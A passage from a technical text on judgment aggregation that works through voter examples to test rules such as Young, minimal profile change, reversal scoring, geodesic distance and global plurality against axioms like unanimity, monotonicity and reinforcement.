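Both rules return the feasible sets that need the fewest removals or reversals before no majority opposes any of their verdicts. A tie is enough, because a tied issue can be decided either way. If the majority set is consistent from the start, its completions need no removals or reversals, so both rules are majority-preserving.

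For the profile of seventeen voters, the costs are:

| Way of restoring consistency | Margins overruled | Voters to remove | Judgments to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept "p and q" | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Reject q | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Reject "p and r" and "p and s" | 3 and 3 | 3 | 4 |

Removing a voter from the majority side of an issue lowers the margin by one. The same ten voters accept "p and r" and "p and s", so removing three of them produces a tie on both issues. Reversing a voter's judgment on an issue lowers the margin by two but affects only that issue. The Young rule, like leximax, therefore rejects "p and r" and "p and s", while minimal profile change, like the median rule, accepts "p and q".

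The Young rule is also the one that leaves t undecided. The same ten voters accept "p and r" and t, so removing any three of them leaves a tie of seven to seven on t as well. The rule returns one set with t and one without, although t would pass a separate vote by ten to seven. Slavkovik calls this kind of failure a violation of agenda separability, a property close to decomposition. The set without t is not Condorcet admissible.

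Minimal profile change can also return an inadmissible set. Lang and colleagues give an example with three voters, in which each of the last three issues appears on the agenda three times:

| | p | q | p and q | p and r but not q (×3) | q and s but not p (×3) | t, and p if and only if q (×3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
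| Voter 3 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

The smallest change is for voter 1 to reverse three judgments and reject p, q and "p and q". The group then rejects everything. Accepting only p would agree with the same majorities and one more, but it would take at least four reversals, because any voter who gave up only q would also have to change a compound judgment and its copies.

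The Condorcet admissible, Slater, median, ranked agenda and leximax rules depend only on how many voters support each proposition. The Young and minimal profile change rules also depend on which judgments each voter holds together.

### The Young and Dodgson voting rules

The first of these rules is based on a voting rule that H. P. Young proposed in 1977, which elects the candidates who need the fewest voters removed to lose no head-to-head vote. Lang and Slavkovik, in *Judgment Aggregation Rules and Voting Rules*, describe the Young judgment rule as the counterpart of this voting rule. The two agree on elections if the constraint is only that some candidate must be above all the others, because a majority set satisfies this constraint exactly when some candidate is unbeaten. If the constraint is transitivity, the judgment rule must remove voters until the majorities contain no cycle, even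 among losing candidates.

Minimal profile change resembles a voting rule named after Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll). A candidate's Dodgson score is the number of swaps of adjacent candidates on the ballots needed to make them a Condorcet winner, and the lowest score wins. Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, in *Dodgson’s Rule and Young’s Rule*, credit the rule to a pamphlet Dodgson wrote in 1876. Brandt, in *Some Remarks on Dodgson’s Voting Rule*, cites scholars who doubt that Dodgson meant to propose it, and quotes his view that persistent cycles should lead to "no election".

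Lang and colleagues point out that the resemblance is not exact under either constraint on rankings:

- Under transitivity, a reversal is the same as a swap of adjacent candidates, but the two rules have different goals. If d beats a, b and c while those three form a cycle, Dodgson's rule elects d without any swaps. Minimal profile change still has to break the cycle.
- Under the looser constraint, a changed ballot need not be a ranking. A voter with the ballot a, b, c, d can place d above b while keeping d below c, because a is still above everyone. That takes one reversal, whereas Dodgson's rule needs two swaps to move d past both c and b.

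Dodgson's rule also requires a strict majority against every rival, while minimal profile change accepts ties. Some work on judgment aggregation, such as *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation*, nevertheless uses Dodgson's name for one of its rules.

### Whole voters and whole reversals

Both rules violate homogeneity because they cannot remove half a voter or reverse half a judgment. Overturning a majority with margin m takes m/2 reversals, which produce a tie, if m is even, and (m + 1)/2 if m is odd. With an odd number of voters, each overturned majority therefore requires an extra half reversal, which puts options that overturn several majorities at a disadvantage. Doubling the electorate makes every margin even and removes this disadvantage.

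Lang and colleagues show the effect with eleven voters:

| Voters | p and r | p and s | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 voters | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 voters | no | no | yes | no |
| 1 voter | no | no | no | no |
| Support | 6 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

The conflict is the same as for the seventeen voters. These are the numbers of reversals needed:

| Way of restoring consistency | 11 voters | 22 voters |
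|---|---|---|
| Reject "p and r" and "p and s" | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Reject q | 2 | 3 |
| Accept "p and q" | 3 | 5 |

With eleven voters, the first two options tie. In the doubled profile, "p and r" and "p and s" have 12 supporters each out of 22, and one reversal on each is still enough because it produces an 11-11 tie. Proposition q has 14 supporters and needs three reversals to tie, so the rule now returns only the first option.

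Dodgson's rule has a similar problem with ties. Multiplying the electorate increases the number of swaps needed to reverse a defeat, but breaking a tie still takes only one. In an example from Brandt, twelve voters choose among four candidates. Candidate A loses to C by four votes to eight but beats the other two, so A needs three swaps to reach seven votes against C. Candidate D loses to A by five to seven and ties with B and C, so D needs two swaps against A and one to break each tie. A wins with three swaps to D's four. If the electorate triples, A needs seven swaps. D needs four against A but still only one for each tie, so D wins with six.

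The known example for the Young voting rule is larger. Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel (2001) report in *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections* that Peter Fishburn showed the rule is not homogeneous by modifying a profile of Young's with 37 voters and five candidates. Lang and colleagues infer from Young's original example that the corresponding judgment rule is not homogeneous either.

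On other agendas, eleven voters are enough. Suppose a town is considering a stadium, a museum and four small projects. If it builds both the stadium and the museum, it cannot afford any of the small projects.

| | Stadium | Museum | Small projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters | yes | yes | none |
| 4 voters | yes | no | all but one, a different one for each voter |
| 4 voters | no | yes | all but one, a different one for each voter |
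| Support | 7 | 7 | 6 each |

All six projects have majority support, but the town cannot afford them all. Ending the majority for the stadium or the museum requires removing three voters. Keeping both large projects requires ending the majorities for all four small ones. Each small project leads by only one vote, but removing a voter who wants three of them weakens those three majorities and strengthens the fourth, so this also takes three removals. The Young rule therefore returns some sets with both large projects and some with small ones.

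If the electorate doubles, each small project leads by two votes. Removing four voters, each of whom leaves out a different small project, produces a tie of nine to nine on all four. Ending the majority for either the stadium or the museum now requires removing six voters, so the only outcome is to build only those two. In the original electorate, the equivalent change would have been to remove half of each of four voters.

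Brandt quotes Hannu Nurmi's argument for why homogeneity matters. If a rule is not homogeneous, a parliament may decide differently from the people it represents just because it has fewer members, even if it mirrors their opinions exactly.

Fractional scores remove the problem. Rothe and colleagues explain Fishburn's method, which takes the number of changes an outcome needs with q copies of the electorate, divides it by q, and finds the limit as q grows. Copying the electorate then multiplies every outcome's score by the same number, so the outcome with the lowest score stays the same. The method also works for judgment sets. In the example with eleven voters, the fractional scores are 1, 1.5 and 2.5 reversals, so the first option wins however many times the electorate is copied.

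Linear programming finds winners efficiently under the fractional versions of both voting rules, as Young showed for his rule and Rothe and colleagues showed for Dodgson's. No known method finds the winner quickly in every case under either original rule.

Nicolaus Tideman proposed a simpler repair of Dodgson's rule. His version adds up the margins of each candidate's defeats and elects the candidate with the lowest total. Caragiannis and colleagues report that it is homogeneous and monotonic. Tideman's rule is the median rule under the looser constraint, since putting a candidate on top means overruling exactly the majorities against that candidate.

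### Unanimous judgments

The Young rule satisfies strong unanimity. If every voter accepts p, all the voters who remain accept it too, so p is in the majority set and in every output. At least one voter always remains, because a single voter's judgments are consistent.

In the conditional example, removing any one of the three engineers is enough, however many towns are on the agenda. Every output then accepts the forecast of a flood. But if the third engineer is removed, the other two disagree about which route the flood will cut, so the judgments on the road and the railway are tied. One output therefore includes the prediction that the flood will cut both routes in every town, which none of the engineers expects.

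Minimal profile change violates even weak unanimity. All the engineers accept p, the flood, but the first two can each reject it without changing any other judgment. These two reversals create a majority against p and restore consistency. Restoring consistency while keeping p takes one reversal per town, so the two options tie when there are two towns. With three towns, the rule returns only a judgment set that rejects p.

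Rounding affects this result too. With six engineers in the same proportions, rejecting p takes three reversals and each town still takes one, so the options now tie when there are three towns, as they do under the median rule.

### Monotonicity

Lang and colleagues prove by cases that the Young rule is monotonic, but comparing the numbers of voters that must be removed gives a shorter argument. Suppose one voter switches from rejecting p to accepting it.

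- If a feasible set contains p, any removal that was enough for it before the switch is still enough, because support for p has not fallen in the remaining group. Its cost cannot rise.
- If a feasible set rejects p, any removal that is enough for it after the switch was already enough before. Its cost cannot fall.

So if all the cheapest sets contained p before the switch, they all still do.

This argument fails for minimal profile change, because the switch also changes the voter's distance from other feasible sets. Lang and colleagues found a counterexample with 16 issues, three voters and nine feasible sets. At first, the smallest change that makes the majority set consistent is to move the third voter to a feasible set that differs from the voter's own on five issues. The resulting majority set accepts the first issue, p₁, although the third voter rejects p₁ both before and after the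 move.

If the third voter switches to accepting p₁, the same move takes six reversals instead of five, because it must still leave that voter rejecting p₁. Changing three judgments of each of the other two voters also takes six reversals, but leads to an outcome that rejects p₁. The two outcomes tie, so the extra support for p₁ has added an outcome that rejects it.

Dodgson's rule fails voting's version of monotonicity because moving the winner up on a ballot can reduce the number of swaps a rival needs. Brandt gives an example of Fishburn's with 43 voters, in which A wins with three swaps. Candidate C needs two more votes against B, but no ballot has B directly above C, so each vote takes two swaps. Five voters with the ballot B, A, C, D then move A to the top. This places B directly above C on their ballots, and C wins with two swaps. Brandt notes that Fishburn's homogeneous version, which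 allows fractional swaps, still violates monotonicity.

### Reinforcement

Both judgment rules violate reinforcement, because reinforcement implies homogeneity and neither rule satisfies homogeneity. Lang and colleagues derive the reinforcement failure from Young and Levenglick's theorem, as they do for the Slater rule, using the fact that neither rule matches Kemeny's on rankings.

Ann, Bob and Chloé's rankings show the difference for the Young rule. Removing any one of them leaves two voters who agree on only one pair of candidates: b above c for Ann and Chloé, a above b for Ann and Bob, and c above a for Bob and Chloé. Each of the six possible rankings is consistent with at least one of these judgments, so the Young rule returns all six, whereas Kemeny's rule returns only the three on the ballots.

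If a fourth voter joins with the ranking b, a, c, reinforcement requires that ranking to be the only outcome. But the four voters favor b over c by three to one and tie on the other two pairs, so the Young rule returns all three rankings that place b above c.

Minimal profile change returns the same three rankings as Kemeny's rule for Ann, Bob and Chloé, but the two rules can differ with four candidates. Suppose a group can restore consistency by overruling either one majority with a margin of 3 or two majorities with margins of 1 each. Kemeny's rule overrules the two small majorities, because their margins add up to only 2. If voters can make each necessary change by swapping two adjacent candidates on a ballot, both options take two swaps, and minimal profile change returns a tie.

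## Scoring and distance rules that can overrule a consistent majority

Of the ten rules that Lang and colleagues compare, the seven described so far follow the majority verdicts whenever those are consistent, but the other three can overrule them. One gives extra weight to judgments that a voter could not easily give up, another measures distance by counting logical steps instead of issues, and the last depends only on the voter who disagrees most with the outcome.

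### Scoring rules and the Borda count

In *Scoring rules for judgment aggregation*, Dietrich (2014) defines a *scoring rule*, which assigns every proposition a number of points based on each voter's judgment set and returns the feasible sets whose propositions have the most points in total. If a proposition gets one point from each voter who accepts it and none from the others, the result is the median rule.

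Under *reversal scoring*, the points a voter gives a proposition are the number of judgments the voter would have to reverse in order to reject it. A proposition the voter already rejects gets none. Take a court with two premises, where damages are due exactly when the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. The points are in brackets:

| | Valid contract | Breach | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
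| Judge 1 | yes (2) | yes (2) | yes (2) |
| Judge 2 | yes (1) | no (2) | no (2) |
| Judge 3 | no (2) | yes (1) | no (2) |

Judge 2's judgment that the contract is valid gets one point, because the judge could reverse it without changing any other judgment. The denial of a breach gets two, because a judge who accepted the breach would also have to award damages. Awarding damages scores 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. Denying them because there was no breach scores 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, as does denying them because the contract was invalid. The median rule returns a three-way tie here, but reversal scoring denies damages and leaves undecided only which premise failed.

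When the judgments are rankings, reversal scoring is the Borda count. If a voter ranks x above y, reversing that judgment requires moving y up past every candidate between them and then past x, so "x above y" gets as many points as there are places from x down to y. This is the difference between their Borda points on that ballot. Over all voters, "x above y" therefore outscores "y above x" exactly when x has more Borda points than y, and the highest-scoring ranking orders the candidates by Borda total.

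The Borda count can overrule a majority whose members all submit the same complete ranking. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, a gets 6 points, b gets 7 and c gets 2. The resulting ranking is b, a, c, which no voter submitted.

Dietrich regards the points as a measure of how strongly a voter accepts a proposition, and notes that theorists have long disputed whether strength of preference means anything. Reversal scoring is one way to extend the Borda count. Another is to count how many non-overlapping groups of the voter's judgments each imply the proposition. This gives the same points as reversal scoring on rankings but can give different points in other judgment problems.

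Other ways of assigning points produce familiar rules. Dietrich shows that, in the court with two premises and an odd number n of judges, a scoring rule matches the premise-based rule if and only if a vote on a premise earns more than n − 2 times as many points as a vote on damages. With nine judges, it must earn more than seven times as many.

### Reversal scoring without unanimity or monotonicity

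All scoring rules satisfy reinforcement and homogeneity, because they add up points over voters. On rankings, where reversal scoring gives Borda points, it also satisfies strong unanimity and monotonicity. If every voter ranks x above y, each gives x more points than y. A voter who moves x from just below y to just above it gives x one more point and y one fewer.

Lang and colleagues found that both properties fail on other agendas. Their example for unanimity has 13 issues and four feasible sets. It fits a case in which three mechanics agree that a machine has a fault, but each suspects a different one. Only one of the three possible faults can occur at a time, and each would damage its own four parts. The issues are whether the machine has a fault and whether each of the 12 parts is damaged. Three of the feasible sets describe the three faults, and the fourth says that there is no fault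 and no damage.

A mechanic who gives up "the machine has a fault" moves to the fourth set and reverses five judgments, one about the fault and four about parts. Giving up "this part is damaged" also reverses five. But to accept damage to a part that the suspected fault would leave undamaged, the mechanic has to switch to another fault, which reverses eight. Each "damaged" judgment therefore gets 5 points and each "undamaged" judgment gets 8.

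| | Points for the 12 parts | Points for the verdict on a fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanic's judgment set | 4 × 5 + 8 × 16 = 148 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 163 |
| No fault | 12 × 16 = 192 | 0 | 192 |

Reversal scoring selects the judgment that the machine is fine, which every mechanic denies, so it violates even weak unanimity. The median rule selects the same judgment, but only by 24 to 23. If each fault damages just two parts, the median rule keeps the unanimous judgment by 13 to 12, while reversal scoring still rejects it by 48 to 47. Reversal scoring does worse because it gives more points to the mechanics' denials, on which they disagree, than to the fault they all accept.

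The failure of monotonicity comes from a different feature of the points. When a voter changes one judgment, the distance to other feasible sets changes as well, and with it the points for issues on which the voter's mind has not changed. Lang and colleagues give an example with 14 issues, 29 feasible sets and two voters, one of whom accepts everything while the other rejects everything. The rule returns four tied sets, each of which rejects the first issue, p₁. Then the first voter also decides to reject p₁. These are that voter's points for his or her own judgments:

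| Issue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 1 (for accepting it) | 1 (for rejecting it) |
| Each of p₂ to p₁₀ | 2 | 1 |
| Each of p₁₁ to p₁₄ | 2 | 3 |

Before the switch, the voter could give up one of p₂ to p₁₀ only by also giving up p₁. After the switch, the voter already rejects p₁, so one reversal is enough. Giving up one of p₁₁ to p₁₄ now takes more reversals than before, because the nearest sets that reject any of them accept p₁.

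Each of the four winning sets accepts eight of the nine issues that lost a point and all four that gained one. It also gains a point for rejecting p₁, so its total falls from 29 to 26. The set that accepts only p₁, p₁₂, p₁₃ and p₁₄ gains three points and loses one, rising from 25 to 27. It becomes the only output, so the group now accepts p₁ because a voter turned against it.

In this example, the points for one issue depend on judgments about the others. The median rule avoids this by giving every accepted proposition one point. Lang and colleagues leave open whether some other natural extension of the Borda count is monotonic.

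### Distance in logical steps

Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins proposed a distance that does not count a disagreement separately when it follows from another. In the court with two premises, a judge who accepts everything and one who denies only the breach and the damages differ on two issues. But both accept that the contract is valid, so their disagreement about damages follows from the one about the breach, and the distance between them is one.

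A feasible set lies *between* two others if it contains every judgment on which they agree. Two sets are neighbors if no third set lies between them. The *geodesic distance* between two sets is the number of steps on the shortest path through neighbors from one to the other. The geodesic rule returns the feasible sets with the smallest total distance to the voters' judgment sets. Two rankings are neighbors exactly when they differ by one swap of adjacent candidates, so on rankings this is Kemeny's rule, which preserves majorities.

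It does not do so on every agenda. Lang and colleagues use eleven voters and the issues p, q, r and the three biconditionals between them:

| Voters | p | q | r | p iff q | p iff r | q iff r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 voters | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 voters | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2 voters | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 2 voters | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
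| 2 voters | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Support | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

A majority accepts each of the six propositions, and the six are consistent together. But any two of the eight feasible sets on this agenda are neighbors, so they count as one step apart however many issues they disagree on. The rule therefore returns the most common judgment set, which three voters hold and which rejects p.

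The geodesic rule also violates weak unanimity. Lang and colleagues show this with 13 issues, but four are enough. Suppose the issues are whether each of three parts is damaged and whether at least one of them is. Three mechanics each think that a different part is the only damaged one. "Only the first" and "only the second" are two steps apart, because "both the first and the second" lies between them. "None" is one step from each mechanic's view, so its total distance is 3. Each mechanic's own set has a total distance of 4, and every other set has more. The rule therefore returns "none", although all three mechanics believe that at least one part is damaged. The median rule keeps that unanimous judgment.

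Lang and colleagues mistakenly list the geodesic rule as monotonic. Their proof assumes that if J lies between K and L, then J is at least as close to L as K is. That holds when distance is the number of issues on which two sets differ, but the geodesic rule measures distance along paths through neighbors, which can make a detour. A counterexample has eight issues and ten feasible sets, written as the propositions they accept: nothing, p, pq, pqr, pqrst, s, u, uv, tuvw and pw. Three voters hold "nothing", pqrst and tuvw, and the first then switches to accepting p.

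| | Steps to voter 1, before | Steps to voter 1, after | Steps to voters 2 and 3 | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pqrst | 2 | 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 | 4 |
| tuvw | 3 | 2 | 1 and 0 | 4 | 3 |

Every other set has a total of at least 4 both times. The shortest path from "nothing" to pqrst takes two steps, through s. Going from p to pqrst through s takes more than two steps, even though p agrees with pqrst on one more issue than "nothing" does. The path from p to tuvw is shorter than the path from "nothing", because it can go through pw. The output therefore changes from a set that accepts p to one that rejects it, because p gained a supporter.

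The geodesic rule minimizes a sum of distances, so it satisfies reinforcement and homogeneity. Like reversal scoring, it fails unanimity and monotonicity.

### Minimizing the largest distance

The *largest-distance rule* counts how many issues each feasible set disagrees on with the voter it differs from most, and returns the sets with the lowest count. It suits a group that cares most about its worst-off member, and its result doesn't depend on how many voters hold each view. Suppose a group votes on two unrelated issues, p and q. One voter accepts both, one accepts only q, and a thousand reject both. The rule accepts q and rejects p, because this set differs from each voter on at most one issue, while every other set differs from some voter on both.

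Such a compromise can reject a proposition that every voter accepts. In an example from Lang and colleagues, two voters judge p, q, r, s and the proposition that all four have the same answer. One voter accepts all four and the other rejects all four, so both accept the fifth proposition. The two voters' sets differ on four issues. A set that accepts exactly two of p, q, r and s differs from each voter's set on three issues, namely two of those four and the fifth proposition. The rule returns the six sets of this kind, all of which reject the fifth proposition, so it again violates weak unanimity.

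Monotonicity holds. An improvement for p brings one voter closer to every set that contains p and moves that voter farther from every set that does not. The largest distance therefore cannot rise for sets that contain p or fall for sets that do not. Homogeneity also holds, because copying the voters adds no new distances.

The rule that minimises the largest distance to any individual's judgment set fails reinforcement because merging two groups can add outputs they did not share. It does satisfy subset-reinforcement, which requires every output the groups share to remain an output after the merger. If J is an output for both groups, its largest distance in the merged group is the larger of the two groups' minimum values, and no set can do better. Lang and colleagues state only that at least one shared output survives a merger, but by this argument all of them do.

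Superset-reinforcement fails because the group with the larger distances can hide the other group's preferences. In an example with three unrelated issues, p, q and r, the first group has one voter who accepts all three and another who rejects all three. The six sets that accept one or two issues tie, because each differs from both voters on at most two issues. The second group has a single voter, who accepts only q and r, and the rule returns that voter's set. This set is one of the six, so reinforcement requires it to be the only outcome when the two groups are combined.

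In the merged group, the set that accepts only p is no longer selected, because it differs from the new voter on all three issues. The other five still have a largest distance of two, so they tie. Lang and colleagues mistakenly list all six as the merged outcome, but reinforcement fails either way.

### What reinforcement characterizes

The earlier theorems by Smith and Young, which derive point systems from reinforcement, assume that each ballot is a ranking. Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, allows any finite set of possible ballots. A voting rule must then add up points if it satisfies three conditions:

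- reinforcement;
- *overwhelming majority*, which is the continuity condition from Young's theorem, under which a relatively small group can only break ties;
- neutrality, which means that for any way of relabeling the outcomes, some way of relabeling the ballots makes the rule look the same.

We can apply this to judgments by treating each feasible judgment set as an outcome and giving points to whole sets. Dietrich's more general class of *set scoring rules* also gives points to whole sets, and it includes every rule that minimizes a sum of distances. Neutrality is an obstacle because it requires the rule to treat all feasible sets as interchangeable. If relabeling the outcomes relabels the ballots in the same way, a voter's points for a set can depend only on whether the voter submitted that set. The sensible rule of this kind returns the most frequently submitted judgment set, but Dietrich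 objects that it ignores what the sets contain.

Myerson uses neutrality only to guarantee enough variety in the ties. He could instead assume that for any group of outcomes, there is a profile containing every possible ballot in which exactly those outcomes win. Many good rules also fail this condition. For example, with two unrelated issues, the median rule never returns just "accept both" and "accept neither", because if those two outcomes tie for first place, each issue is evenly split and all four outcomes tie.

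Without either condition, reinforcement and overwhelming majority allow some rules that are not scoring rules, even if every outcome can win alone. Myerson constructs one with four outcomes and ballots colored red, yellow and blue. When the colors are about equally common, outcome 1 beats outcome 2, outcome 2 beats outcome 3, and outcome 3 beats outcome 1. Point totals cannot form such a cycle. The rule avoids a contradiction by electing outcome 4 in these cases.

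Myerson also derives reinforcement from a condition about voting blocs. If a change in a bloc's votes can help x against y given some votes by everyone else, the same change must not help y against x given other votes. Suppose this condition holds and all outcomes tie when nobody votes. Suppose also that x wins in two separate groups and y wins when they merge. If the first group joins the second, x wins before and y wins after. If the first group votes alone, y is tied for first before anyone votes and x wins after. Adding the first group's votes would therefore help y in one case and x in the other, unless x and y both win before and after in each case. So y must also win in both separate groups, and x must also win in the merged group, as reinforcement requires.

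Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker (2015), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, use reinforcement to characterize a rule similar to the Borda count. Each teacher divides the students into a higher and a lower group, neither of which may be empty. The *mean rule* counts how many teachers place each student in the higher group. Students with above-average counts go in the higher group, and those with exactly the average count can go in either.

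Rankings of three candidates have the same structure. If the issues are "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a", the only forbidden sets of answers are all yes and all no, which are the two cycles. On this agenda, the mean rule is the Borda count. The five ballots above give the issues 3, 5 and 2 supporters, an average of 3⅓. Only "b above c" has above-average support, so the ranking is again b, a, c.

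The mean rule is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Duddy and colleagues adapt from Young's 1974 characterization of the Borda count. It treats all students alike. If there is only one teacher, it copies that teacher's judgments. If, for every student, half of the teachers place that student high, it declares every student tied. Finally, if it places a student high for one group of teachers, and places the student high or declares a tie for another group, it places the student high for the two groups combined. The same holds for low.

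This last axiom is the single-proposition version of reinforcement. The mean rule can satisfy it because the rule does not always follow a majority that agrees on a whole judgment set.

To see why the average decides, we pick one of k students and merge k − 1 versions of the electorate, rotating the other students through each other's places. The verdict on the chosen student is the same in each version, so it is the same in the merged electorate. The other students now have equal counts, and the chosen student's count is higher than theirs exactly when it was above the average in the original electorate. If it is higher, we add teachers who all place this student low until every count is equal. The axioms then require a complete tie. The added teachers alone would place the student low, so the original verdict must have been high for the merger to produce a tie.

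On this agenda, the mean rule satisfies strong unanimity, monotonicity, homogeneity and reinforcement. If all teachers place a student high, the student's count is above the average, because every teacher places somebody low. One more high placement raises a student's count by 1 and the average by only 1/k. When groups merge, each student's difference from the average is the sum of the differences in the separate groups. The median rule also satisfies all four axioms here, and it preserves majorities.

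Duddy and colleagues doubt that their method extends to every agenda. Zwicker generalizes differently in *Universal and Symmetric Scoring Rules for Binary Relations*, by scoring how similar a ballot is to an outcome. Under this scoring, plurality voting, approval voting, Kemeny's rule and a version of the mean rule differ only in which ballots and outcomes they permit.

For complete rankings, *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* replaces the Condorcet condition in the Young–Levenglick theorem with continuity and proportionality, and shows that only the squared Kemeny rule satisfies the resulting axioms. This rule chooses the ranking with the smallest sum of squared distances to the ballots. When the ballots contain just two different rankings, proportionality requires the output to agree with each ranking on a share of the pairs they order differently that is as close as possible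 to that ranking's share of the ballots.

The squared rule is intended for combining criteria. Suppose a traveler sorts hotels with a weight of 70% on price and 30% on reviews, and the two rankings differ on ten pairs of hotels. The squared rule follows price on seven pairs and reviews on three, while Kemeny's rule ignores the reviews. The two rankings on the five ballots above differ on two pairs, and 60% and 40% of two pairs both round to one, so the squared rule returns b, a, c, as the Borda count does.

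Under the squared rule, a ranking with a share α of the votes disagrees with the output on at most √((1 − α)/α) of all pairs. If the ranking has 80% of the votes, that is at most half of the pairs, whereas Kemeny's rule would output the ranking itself.

### Voters who leave issues open

All these results about judgments assume that every voter answers every question. *Collective Decisions with Incomplete Individual Opinions* (Terzopoulou, 2021) drops this assumption and treats a voter who skips an issue as having no opinion on it. The thesis characterizes quota rules for incomplete judgments. For incomplete preferences, it characterizes positional scoring rules and generalizations of the Borda count. It also studies the axioms that *weight rules* satisfy.

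When voters can skip questions, a rule that adds up votes must specify how much each answer counts. It could give every answer a weight of 1, or give every voter a total weight of 1 to divide equally among their answers. Suppose four climate experts answer "no, yes, no" on p, "if p then q", and q, and three others answer only the first question, with "yes". If every answer has a weight of 1, p loses four to three and the group adopts the four experts' view.

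If each voter has the same total weight, each of the four experts contributes 1/3 per answer. Then p leads by 3 to 4/3, a margin of 5/3, while the verdicts for the conditional and against q each have a margin of 4/3. These three verdicts are inconsistent, and giving up either of the last two loses the least, so the group accepts p. Both methods add up scores over voters and so satisfy reinforcement. But the second overrules the majority of those who voted on p, even though the majority verdicts on the three issues were consistent.

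## Which combinations can be met together

The table gives the results for the ten rules that Lang and colleagues compare, plus plurality over whole judgment sets, which the next part explains. "Yes" means the rule satisfies the axiom on every agenda, and "no" means it violates the axiom on at least one.

| Rule | Weak unanimity | Strong unanimity | Monotonicity | Homogeneity | Reinforcement | Majority preservation |
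|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet admissible | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Slater | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Median | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ranked agenda | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Leximax | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Young | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Minimal profile change | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Reversal scoring | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
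| Geodesic | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Largest distance | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Plurality over judgment sets | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

None of the first ten rules combines reinforcement with even weak unanimity. This might suggest that the two axioms conflict, but plurality satisfies both.

### Plurality over whole judgment sets

Plurality returns the feasible judgment set that the most voters submitted, or several sets if they tie. Dietrich and List call it the *global plurality rule*, to distinguish it from choosing the most common answer on each issue separately, which can produce inconsistent judgments. They say it meets every condition of their impossibility theorem except independence. It is also a simple case of the set scoring rules that Dietrich describes, with each voter giving one point to their own judgment set and none to the others.

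The rule satisfies all four axioms on every agenda:

- Strong unanimity: some voter submitted each output set, so each one contains every proposition that all voters accept.
- Monotonicity: an improvement for p moves one vote from a set without p to a set with p. If all the winning sets contained p, they keep their votes, and no set without p gains any.
- Reinforcement: merging two groups adds up the votes for each set, so the proof for scores applies.
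- Homogeneity follows from reinforcement.

The four axioms are therefore compatible whatever the agenda. But plurality satisfies them at a high cost, which three unconnected issues are enough to show:

| Voters | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 voters | no | no | no |
| 1 voter | yes | yes | no |
| 1 voter | yes | no | yes |
| 1 voter | yes | yes | yes |
| Support | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

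Majority voting accepts only a, which is a consistent outcome. Plurality rejects everything, because two voters agree on that and no other judgment set has more than one vote. The three supporters of a lose because they disagree about b and c. If the group voted on each issue separately, plurality would give the same result as majority voting and a would pass. An opponent of a could therefore defeat it by putting unrelated questions on the same ballot.

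With more issues, a much smaller minority can win. Ten further issues allow 1,024 combinations of answers. Suppose 1,024 voters accept a and each gives a different combination of answers to the other ten issues, while two voters reject everything. Plurality then rejects a, because rejecting everything is the only full set of answers that more than one voter gives. Strong unanimity doesn't prevent this, since it requires a to be accepted only when every voter accepts it.

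Monotonicity for judgments also requires less of this rule than voting theory's version would. Suppose two voters rank three candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, a, c, and one ranks them b, c, a. The first two rankings tie with two votes each, so a and b are both winners. If the fifth voter moves a up from last place to second, the ranking b, a, c has three votes and b wins alone. Candidate a has lost by moving up, which voting theory's version forbids but the version for judgments allows.

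### Adding majority rule

To exclude plurality, we need an axiom that makes the group take account of majorities on individual issues. One demanding axiom of this kind is ensemble supermajority efficiency, which requires smaller majorities to give way to larger ones across several problems at once. Nehring and Pivato proved that on thick agendas, only the median rule can satisfy this axiom together with continuity and reinforcement. So if the median rule violates unanimity on some thick agenda, no rule can satisfy unanimity and these three axioms there.

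The conditional example with four towns has such an agenda. Its thirteen issues are p and, for each town, q, r and the conditional "if p then q or r". If some linear equation held among the margins for every profile, it would hold for any profile with just one voter, where each margin is +1 for a yes and −1 for a no. When two feasible sets differ on only one issue, the equation can hold for both only if that issue's coefficient is zero.

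- If a voter rejects p, every conditional is true, so the voter can switch any q or r without changing anything else. Each q and r therefore has a coefficient of zero.
- If a voter accepts q for every town, every conditional is true whether or not the voter accepts p. The voter can switch p alone, so its coefficient is also zero.
- If a voter accepts p and rejects r for some town, switching q also switches that town's conditional and nothing else. Since q has a coefficient of zero, the conditional does too.

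All thirteen coefficients are zero, so there is no such equation and the agenda is thick. With four towns, the median rule rejects the engineers' unanimous forecast p. So no rule on this agenda satisfies ensemble supermajority efficiency, continuity, reinforcement and weak unanimity together. Like the theorem, this result concerns rules that treat all voters alike.

Two changes to the median rule preserve unanimous judgments here. If the margins are squared, the rule no longer satisfies reinforcement. If p is given twice the weight of the other issues, it no longer satisfies ensemble supermajority efficiency.

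To see why both changes work, suppose everyone accepts p. For each town, a voter can then agree with at most two of the verdicts "the conditional is true", "not q" and "not r". Their average support is at most two thirds, so the smallest of the three has a margin of at most a third of the voters. With margins as shares of the electorate, these are the largest possible cost of keeping p and the cost of rejecting it:

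| Rule | Keeping p, at most | Rejecting p |
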